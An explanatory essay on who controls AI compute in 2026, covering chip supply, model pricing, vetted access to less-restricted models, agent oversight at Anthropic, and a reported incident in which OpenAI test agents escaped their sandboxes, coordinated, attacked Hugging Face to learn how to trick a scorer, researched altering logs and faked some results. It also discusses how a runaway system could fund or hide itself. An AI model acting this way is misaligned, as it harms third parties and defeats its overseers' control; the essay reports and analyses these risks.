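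Nearly all these designers depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC, and on a few suppliers of other parts. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of the processors themselves, held back production in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that feed data to the processor, and advanced packaging is the process that joins the two. Factories for memory or packaging take a long time to build, so a sudden increase in demand mainly raises prices at first.

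During a shortage, chip designers have some say in who gets compute. Nvidia has supported and invested in neoclouds so that a few hyperscalers do not dominate its market. This helps spread ownership, but it also leaves the neoclouds dependent on Nvidia.

To match the compute that OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, a newcomer would need about 690,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At up to $50,000 each, including racks and networking, they would cost as much as $34 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A public computing programme would face the same prices and wait for the same chips.

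## On what terms can people use the strongest models?

Very few organisations can afford a frontier data centre, but many people can pay to send requests to one. In the United States, a Google AI Pro subscription costs $20 a month and includes Gemini 4 Argon, the company's most capable model, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google decides how much subscribers can use the model, which requests it will carry out and when to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest public models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on similar terms.

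### What does a month's pay buy?

Programmers and companies often pay by the token, with one price for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Argon costs $2 and $10 until 30 November 2026, and $4 and $20 after that, according to Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026). Prices for Astra start at $10 per million tokens read, according to OpenAI.

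A full-time worker on the median wage in the United States earns roughly $5,000 a month before tax. Suppose she spends it all on Fable 5.1, for work in which the model reads three tokens for each one it writes. Every million tokens written would cost her $80 ($50 for the writing and $30 for the reading), so she could buy 62.5 million written tokens. One copy of the model, writing 100 tokens (about 75 words) a second, would take 174 hours to produce that many.

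| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Tokens written for $5,000 | Hours of writing by one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 62.5 million | 174 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, to 30 November 2026 | $2 / $10 | 312.5 million | 868 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, afterwards | $4 / $20 | 156 million | 434 |

At Fable 5.1's prices, her monthly pay would cover one copy of the model running during office hours for a month, with nothing left to live on. Somebody who earns $500 a month would get a tenth as much at the same prices.

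These figures overstate the cost of long jobs in which an agent keeps rereading the same material. Once Fable 5.1 has processed a text and stored the result, rereading it costs $0.25 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Google's discount for rereading with Argon is 95%. A subscription can also be much cheaper than paying by the token, but the provider decides how much use it includes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Google lets only its Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, use Argon in its coding tool Antigravity.

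A large employer faces the same list prices but can spend much more. A firm that spends $200 a month on each of its 50,000 employees spends $10 million a month in total. At Fable 5.1's prices, that would keep about 480 copies writing day and night, and a customer this large may well negotiate a discount. Developers do not pay list prices to use their own models. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent chips, as much as 250,000 median workers earn, although many of those chips presumably serve customers.

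Money therefore limits how much AI people can use far more than whether they can use it. For some kinds of work, however, customers cannot buy the full model at any publicly listed price.

### One model, two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

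Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that scan for possible misuse. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it instead. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in software, which it previously blocked. But the older models still handle requests for exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), penetration testing (testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission), and life sciences research and development.

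Most customers will rarely notice the safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The underlying model is the same, so the safeguards probably explain much of this difference, though some of it may be chance. But a penetration tester loses access to the strongest model for the main part of her job.

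OpenAI put a similar limit on Astra. At launch, the public version would review code for security problems but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Customers also give up some privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, even when customers reached the model through another company's cloud. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to study "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It promised not to train models on the records. Many customers complained, and a law firm or hospital may find this condition hard to accept.

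Anthropic then worked with more than 100 business customers on a replacement, which stores the records on cloud machines that the customer controls. If someone has to read the records, the customer's staff do so by default. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. Large customers can evidently get terms changed within a few months, but an individual with a $20 subscription has little bargaining power.

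Another restriction is on distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic considers this dangerous because the copy might have no safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. To make distillation harder, Anthropic no longer lets new accounts edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning. It expects that extending this rule to everyone will disrupt a few customers' own software.

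### Who gets the full version?

Anthropic and the US government have together chosen who can use Anthropic's least restricted models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run important software. The group included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could help criminals break into computer systems and no safeguards were yet strong enough to prevent this.

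By September there were two application programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit others, including foreign ones. Its announcement explains how to apply but doesn't mention a way to appeal.

OpenAI limited access to Astra under its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out precautions for each level of risk. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) says such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and planned to give other paying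 customers access within days. The delay annoyed users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

Only a small group of "alpha testers" received Astra's full cyber capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they included the US government and others responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose well. The company planned to admit more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved.

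Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program, which serves cyber defenders such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies. These members and Google's internal teams could use a version without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google said it was releasing the model in phases for safety reasons. It was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release.

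On 13 October, Google opened Argon to paying customers worldwide. It also said it would admit hundreds more partners to the programme and give 10,000 scientists six months of free access to the top tier of Antigravity, as CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports.

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind sets the most detailed conditions for partners. It says in *Fairwind Program* that it checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track what those teams do, and may not share or resell the model. Google promises to reply to eligible applicants that meet its criteria, but it is unclear whether others would hear back.

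In all three cases, the company that runs the programme also judges the applications. A rejected applicant does not seem to have anyone outside the company to appeal to.

### How can a customer lose access?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. It describes these events in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

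The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. According to the company, the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This account comes from a company that was losing business, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

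Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law, which this order did not follow. Anthropic complied with the order and tried to persuade the government to change its decision. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared, according to tbreak. Its customers had received no notice, and they had no obvious part in settling the dispute because it was between Anthropic and the government.

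An order that distinguishes between citizens and foreigners is hard to apply to a service that does not know its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for its clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to determine nationality. If they introduce them, a similar future order could cut off only non-American users. That would be less disruptive for Americans, but it would probably make such an order easier to issue.

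A provider can also withdraw access for business reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a company whose code editor lets programmers use models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had just bought Cursor, and OpenAI tied its decision to the purchase. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, giving Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare. Suppliers can normally choose their customers, so Cursor could do little except negotiate unless its contract or competition law protected it. Companies in this industry do supply rivals when it benefits them, as SpaceX does by renting data centres to Anthropic.

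Programmers who use Cursor can presumably still reach OpenAI's models in other ways. A company that has built its whole product on a single model is much worse off, because it might have to rewrite and retest its software in 11 weeks, or overnight.

### How long do developers have a model to themselves?

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians could test and use those results without trusting the model or the company. But they could not ask the model their own questions. OpenAI chose which problems the model worked on and which answers to publish.

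OpenAI had already announced a result from the same model in September, so it had probably been using the model for at least a few weeks by the time the manuscripts appeared. The gap between OpenAI's access and the public's was still growing because there was no public version. Other releases allow a better estimate of how long this gap lasts.

| Model | In limited use | On general sale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
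| Anthropic's Mythos class | April 2026 | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 6–10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August, in OpenAI's tests | Days after 3 September | More than 3 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September or earlier | Not by early October | Unknown |

All of these figures are minimums for the developer's own head start, since its staff can use a model before any outside partner does. They also describe the model as a whole, and particular abilities can take longer to reach the public. In April, the first outside partners could use a Mythos-class model to look for software flaws, but Anthropic did not permit ordinary customers to do so until September, four to five months later. The safeguards still block exploit writing.

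A delay of a few weeks makes no difference to a shop owner who wants cheaper boxes. It matters more to a developer's competitors, because the developer can use a new model in its own business first. Help Net Security reports that before Google announced Argon, agents running on the model had improved the use of memory across its data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes (about 330 trillion bytes). If each model also helps to build the next, the developer gets that help early every time, and repeated short leads could give it a larger advantage than their length suggests. Nobody outside these companies can measure how much larger.

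### Are restrictions on the strongest models justified?

One reason to restrict the strongest models is that attackers and defenders often need the same information. A list of flaws in a hospital's software helps whoever gets it first. If defenders have the strongest model for a while before anyone else, they can repair the flaws before attackers find them. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI argues that this opportunity is shrinking because attackers will increasingly use AI too, including for attacks that need no human involvement.

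Biology raises the same problem. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated protein models, without being trained for the task. This ability could speed up the development of medicines, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Defenders can't fix human bodies in advance the way they can patch software, so a head start would help them less here, and the argument for lasting restrictions is stronger.

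Restrictions are useful only if they are hard to get around. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one and aims to make doing so slow and expensive. Such restrictions delay access to what they block, but the delay is shorter if another developer soon releases an equally capable model without safeguards, for instance with open weights.

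It is much less clear whether defenders use the time well. Google says Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use around the world, but it has not said whether anyone has fixed the flaw. Thirteen days would be very little time for hospitals in many countries to install an update. However, Google's partners can keep using the version without guardrails, so their advantage did not end when the public version went on sale.

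The strongest objection to these programmes is that they leave out many of the people who need protection. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models from several developers had been refusing many defenders' requests. A hospital in Brazil may face the same criminals as one in Boston, yet it could not have used Mythos 5.1 in September, when all the users were American. Large software companies were already among the richest companies in the world, but they were a sensible place to start because a repair to their products protects everyone who uses them.

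The firms that choose the defenders also sell to them. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Its concern about hacking may still be sincere, since it also delayed Astra, its most valuable new product, by several weeks. But the revenue gives OpenAI a reason to favour applicants who will become large customers, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has done so.

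Competition gives users some protection against developers' excessive caution. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interfered so often. The article also reports Anthropic's announcement that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions. Competition helps much less when every leading developer restricts the same ability, as all three now do with advanced cyber work.

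People can sometimes benefit from the full version without having access to it. Anthropic runs Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. The security company Wiz uses Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fixes serious problems for free. Such services can reach far more organisations than the vetted programmes, and they give attackers much less that they could misuse. The customer still depends on the provider to decide what to look for.

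The danger from exploits and viruses justifies keeping some abilities off general sale, at least for a time, but not every feature of the current arrangements. A developer might have good reason to keep its testers' names secret, since criminals could target them. It could still publish its criteria, explain each refusal and let someone independent review the decision, because none of this would help anyone write an exploit.

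Barak and Edelman assumed that defenders would have AI about as good as the attackers'. At present this is true mainly of defenders that an AI developer has approved. The rest have to hope that the approved defenders, or a service like Claude Security, will find the flaws in the software they all use before an attacker does.

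## Can AI systems hold computing power of their own?

A person who wants more compute can buy chips, rent them or pay for a hosted model. An AI system has no money or legal identity of its own, but it can still come to control compute. Its operator can assign chips to run it, or give it a budget and let it decide what to run. Both are already routine at AI companies. A system might also take over machines without permission, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents broke into another company's machines. A country could also change its laws to let AI systems own chips, though this is still only a proposal.

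### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a news report on figures the company published in September. Anthropic assigns the compute these agents run on. A research agent may have to decide which experiments are worth running, so its operator can set a compute limit and let the agent choose within it. The agent may not use all of it. Both research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model budget unspent.

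Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large parts of the work under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic does not claim AL5 for any of the work it measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system at that level would find a problem, decide how to solve it, then build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

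The 26% is a rough estimate of the share of work, not of compute. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages, and may well misjudge how much supervision a task received if the supervisor gave it in person. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier staff survey about AI use in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

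METR later spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the work considerably. But it agreed that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, so other researchers cannot fully check them.

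### What does it mean to direct so many agents?

Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. Someone supervising 30 agents would face a new decision every 2.7 seconds. Spending ten seconds on each of the billion decisions would have taken more than 17,000 people working full time for the month.

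Other software does most of the checking instead. Raj reports that an automated monitor examines every action on the platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked roughly 21,000 decisions in the month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person each week.

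The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses much of the danger. Anthropic could learn more by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. Whichever explanation is right, people direct the agents by choosing goals, setting permissions and budgets, and looking at the results and the occasional alarm, not by approving each step. Directors control a large company's staff in a similar way, but they can usually rely on many layers of human managers who would object to something outrageous.

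Even this lighter supervision slows the work. Human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If writing and reviewing a program each take half the time, writing the code instantly makes the whole job only twice as fast. Any further gain has to come from faster review, so a company in a race has a strong reason to hand review over to AI as well.

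People can control budgets more easily than individual decisions. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion of that compute. Managers can set such a share without reading any transcripts, as long as the agents use their compute for the assigned jobs.

### Agents that left their assigned task

OpenAI's agents did not do this in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models could attack software, and the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. It gave each agent an isolated virtual computer, a "sandbox", with no general internet access. Agents could install software packages through a service inside the company. Most were supposed to work alone.

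The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that got stuck began leaving one another messages through the package service. The agents then used flaws in the service to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

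| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent gets unintended internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and gain wide access to its systems |
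| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

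The agents acquired compute during the incident by running code on other people's servers and by pooling what OpenAI had assigned them for separate tasks. One agent, which had a larger budget than another agent with the same task, handed out hundreds of jobs, and the agents that took them often passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI's compute was still running OpenAI's models, but much of it now went to a joint project that no person had approved.

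Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They do not seem to have been looking for a lasting supply of chips. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents were much less organised than a single system carrying out a long plan, but they still defeated the security of two companies.

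No single action stopped the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and activity on the board dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials on its own before OpenAI asked it to, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Meanwhile, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until the alert on 19 July. OpenAI then began ending the runs and later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

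The missing safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI later found in an evaluation that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about internal deployment and testing, where developers use their newest models and may switch safeguards off.

### Could a system keep running without its operator?

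The agents in the July incident depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. They could run programs on Hugging Face's servers, but as far as OpenAI has reported, the model that chose their actions never left OpenAI's machines. To keep operating after its runs ended, a system would have to copy its weights to other chips and keep those chips running.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for some of the skills they would need to hold computing power of their own. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's article on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI cautioned that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had not yet seen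 evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

RepliBench, AISI's set of replication tests, checks component skills separately in a closed environment, using simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible. A model that lacks some of the necessary skills probably cannot replicate by itself. But AISI does not claim that a model that passes every test could do so, because a real bank or cloud company may respond in ways the simulation leaves out.

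AISI's caution about real conditions also predates the strongest models of 2026. In December of that year, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardest simulated company network, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, without human help, to complete a test that had taken five months to design and build. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The result suggests that AI can now break into machines much more easily, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could stay there once the owner tried to remove it.

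Staying there would also cost money. Suppose one copy of a frontier model needs eight H100s. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour that Nebius charged in October 2026, the copy would cost $36 an hour, or about $315,000 a year, and a hundred copies would cost about $32 million a year. A runaway system would have to earn this money or get it from someone, and a cloud company normally wants to know who is paying. Stolen compute has no rental bill, but its owner may notice that the machines are slow or the electricity bill is too high.

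Hiding would be easier on a small scale. A hundred copies would occupy 800 chips, about 0.004% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nobody would find those chips by looking for a gap in the world's total, but the owner of the building might notice them. Training a better successor would be far more conspicuous, since a frontier training run on 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. A hidden system could therefore keep working for some time, but it would have great difficulty matching the developers' rate of improvement unless it found a human partner with a data centre or a way to train with much less compute.

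### Should an AI system be able to own chips?

An AI system cannot lawfully own a data centre in the United States, Britain or the European Union, because the law there does not treat it as a person. Companies are legal persons even though they, like AI systems, have no bodies, and they own most of the world's AI chips. Legislators gave companies this status because it was useful, and could in principle do the same for AI. Idaho and Utah, however, have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

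AI systems can already make deals for people and companies. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person looks at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If a shop owner's AI agent orders too many boxes, the supplier bills the shop owner. A company could also promise in its founding documents to follow an AI system's decisions, which would give the system something close to control over the company's chips. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a company could exist without any human members.

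In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue over certain wrongs. Their main reason is human safety, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings. At present, people are free to delete or retrain an AI system and keep everything it produces, so an unaligned system would have little to lose by resisting. People who knew this would have a reason to disable it first. The system could foresee that, which would give it more reason to resist.

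This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose people and AI each get 3 points a year from peaceful trade and 1 point a year from conflict. A side that attacks while the other is peaceful gets 4 points that year, and its victim gets none. If they meet only once, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if an attack ends trade for good, the attacker gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in every later year. Peace is then the better choice for both if each thinks the relationship has at least a one-in-three chance every year of lasting another year.

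Salib and Goldstein think contracts could create such a relationship. An AI system could do a small job for pay, see the courts enforce the agreement, and then have a reason to take another job. Property rights matter because payment is worth nothing to a system whose operator can take it back, and on this view an AI system that owns some compute has something to lose.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people will continue to have something to sell. In the example, conflict is bad for both sides. If the AI side could win outright and then get 3.5 a year without people, attacking would be its better option from the start, and no court could change that. Contracts might therefore keep the peace with systems about as capable as people but fail with much stronger ones. Salib and Goldstein's supporters can reply that trade often benefits both sides even when one is better at everything,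 because the better side's time is still limited. That reply is less convincing if the stronger side can copy itself for less than it costs to employ a person.

Property rights would also let AI systems accumulate resources faster than people, since a system that spends nothing on food or holidays could reinvest almost everything it earned. A legislature could tax these savings, or let AI systems hold money but not the chips they run on. Either limit would make the rights safer for people but also leave AI systems with less to lose, which weakens the original argument.

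Courts would also have to decide whether a million copies of one set of weights are one owner or a million, and whether a retrained model still owes its predecessor's debts. Companies might use AI "owners" to hold risky assets, so that nobody who could pay damages is liable when something goes wrong. Legislators could solve some of these problems with registration and compulsory insurance, as they have for companies and cars. Establishing that a system wants to trade at all seems much harder, because one that planned to attack later would still have good reason to sign contracts in the meantime.

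### What can an operator switch off?

For now, an AI system on assigned chips can run only while somebody keeps them on. Its operator can therefore shut it down, a power that no employer has over staff. OpenAI could end its agents' runs without negotiating with them, and afterwards it paused some training of its latest models and held back its largest planned run. An operator can stop a system without understanding what it is thinking, even if the system is far more capable than the operator.

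It does depend on somebody noticing the problem. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the rate suggested by Anthropic's figures, 700 agents would make almost 16,000 decisions in that time. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, which would be faster but leave the decision to another piece of software.

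The operator also has to be willing to shut the agents down. After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the package service and resumed its tests because the people responsible did not yet know what the agents had been doing. Even a company that does know may hesitate, since a shutdown delays research and can interrupt service for paying customers. This disruption grows as the company hands more work to agents.

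A capable system may interfere with the controls. The July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters and researched ways to alter the records of their actions. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), agents deliberately produced a false result in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. All of these false results were small, easily noticed tests, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, a switch is safer if the agents cannot reach it through a network. Cutting the electricity would meet that condition, but it would also stop everything else in the building.

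Switching off a machine does not recover stolen data, and a program already installed on somebody else's server may keep running. If the model's weights have been copied, the operator can stop only its own copy. This is normal for open-weight models from the day of release, because no single operator controls all the machines that run them.

Finally, the operator who controls the off switch may not be the one in danger. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and repair its servers, but it could not stop the runs at OpenAI. For several days, neither company knew that OpenAI was the one that could stop them.

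## How could control of compute become power over other people?

Anyone who wants to run a company, an army or a country normally needs other people's cooperation. Employees expect wages and can leave, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Compute that runs capable AI also supplies labour, and whoever controls it does not have to persuade people to do that work.

Suppose an official needs 200 clerks to help him falsify an election result. If each clerk independently has a 2% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that all 200 keep quiet is less than 2%. If he used 200 copies of one AI model instead, they would probably all act alike. If one copy went along with the plan, the others probably would too, and if the developer had trained the model to refuse, all 200 would probably refuse. The official's power therefore depends on who decides how the model behaves, as well as on who has the chips.

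### From chips to workers

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips. We can estimate how many AI workers this could run by multiplying the number of chips by the share that run finished models and by the tokens each chip produces per second, then dividing by the tokens each worker needs per second.

DeepSeek reported that its online service generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours in early 2025, using an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is roughly 1,070 tokens per chip per second. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, because each chip works on many requests at once.

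A frontier model probably takes more compute to run than DeepSeek's, so this example assumes that each chip running it produces 100 tokens a second. It also assumes that half of the chips do inference and that an AI worker writes 20 tokens (about 15 words) a second. The 870,000 inference chips would then produce 87 million tokens a second, enough for 4.35 million AI workers at once.

| Assumption changed | AI workers at once |
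|---|---|
| None | 4.35 million |
| 1,000 tokens per chip per second, close to DeepSeek's rate | 43.5 million |
| 10 tokens per chip per second | 435,000 |
| 5% of chips do inference, not 50% | 435,000 |
| Each worker needs 200 tokens a second, not 20 | 435,000 |
| Both of the last two changes | 43,500 |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row is closest. The AI workers could also work 168 hours a week, so 4.35 million of them would work as many hours as about 18 million people with 40-hour jobs.

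Customers currently use much of this capacity. On the same assumptions, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would need only 6,000 chips, about 0.5% of what the company used at the end of 2025. Real agents may use far more compute than the example assumes. The calculation also counts streams of text without measuring how competent the agents are. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on good ideas too early, and a million more copies might well have given up on the same ideas.

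Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar calculate in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion human-level copies by 2030. They wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their figure is at least 230 times the example's, and it depends on AI becoming as efficient as the human brain for each operation.

### What would people earn?

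If compute can do a person's job, the cost of that compute limits what she can charge. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with compute.

For each kind of work, the model adds up what people do and what compute does. In Restrepo's slides, this is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If matching an hour of bookkeeping takes two units of compute, ten units can do five hours of bookkeeping. People and compute are both limited, so using either for one job leaves less for others.

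Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Generating electricity is plausibly bottleneck work, while playing in a string quartet is plausibly supplementary. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Growth then comes from adding compute. Each person's wage settles at the value of the compute needed to reproduce their work, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

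These wages could be low or high, depending on what else the chips could earn. In the earlier example, an AI worker uses a fifth of a chip. If a chip rents for $4.50 an hour, as at Nebius in October 2026, a person whose work the AI could fully reproduce could not charge much more than 90 cents an hour. But if the chip could earn $450 an hour doing something else, its owner would not use a fifth of it for her job unless the job paid at least $90 an hour. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people and ants. A vastly more capable being has other uses for its time, so it might still gain by trading with a weaker one.

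Workers' share of income can therefore shrink towards zero without anyone's pay falling. Suppose that one unit of compute could do all the work people do, and that output is proportional to the sum of compute and human labour. When the economy has one unit of compute, workers receive half of all income. With ten units they receive about 9%, and with a hundred about 1%. Each worker's pay stays the same while total income grows.

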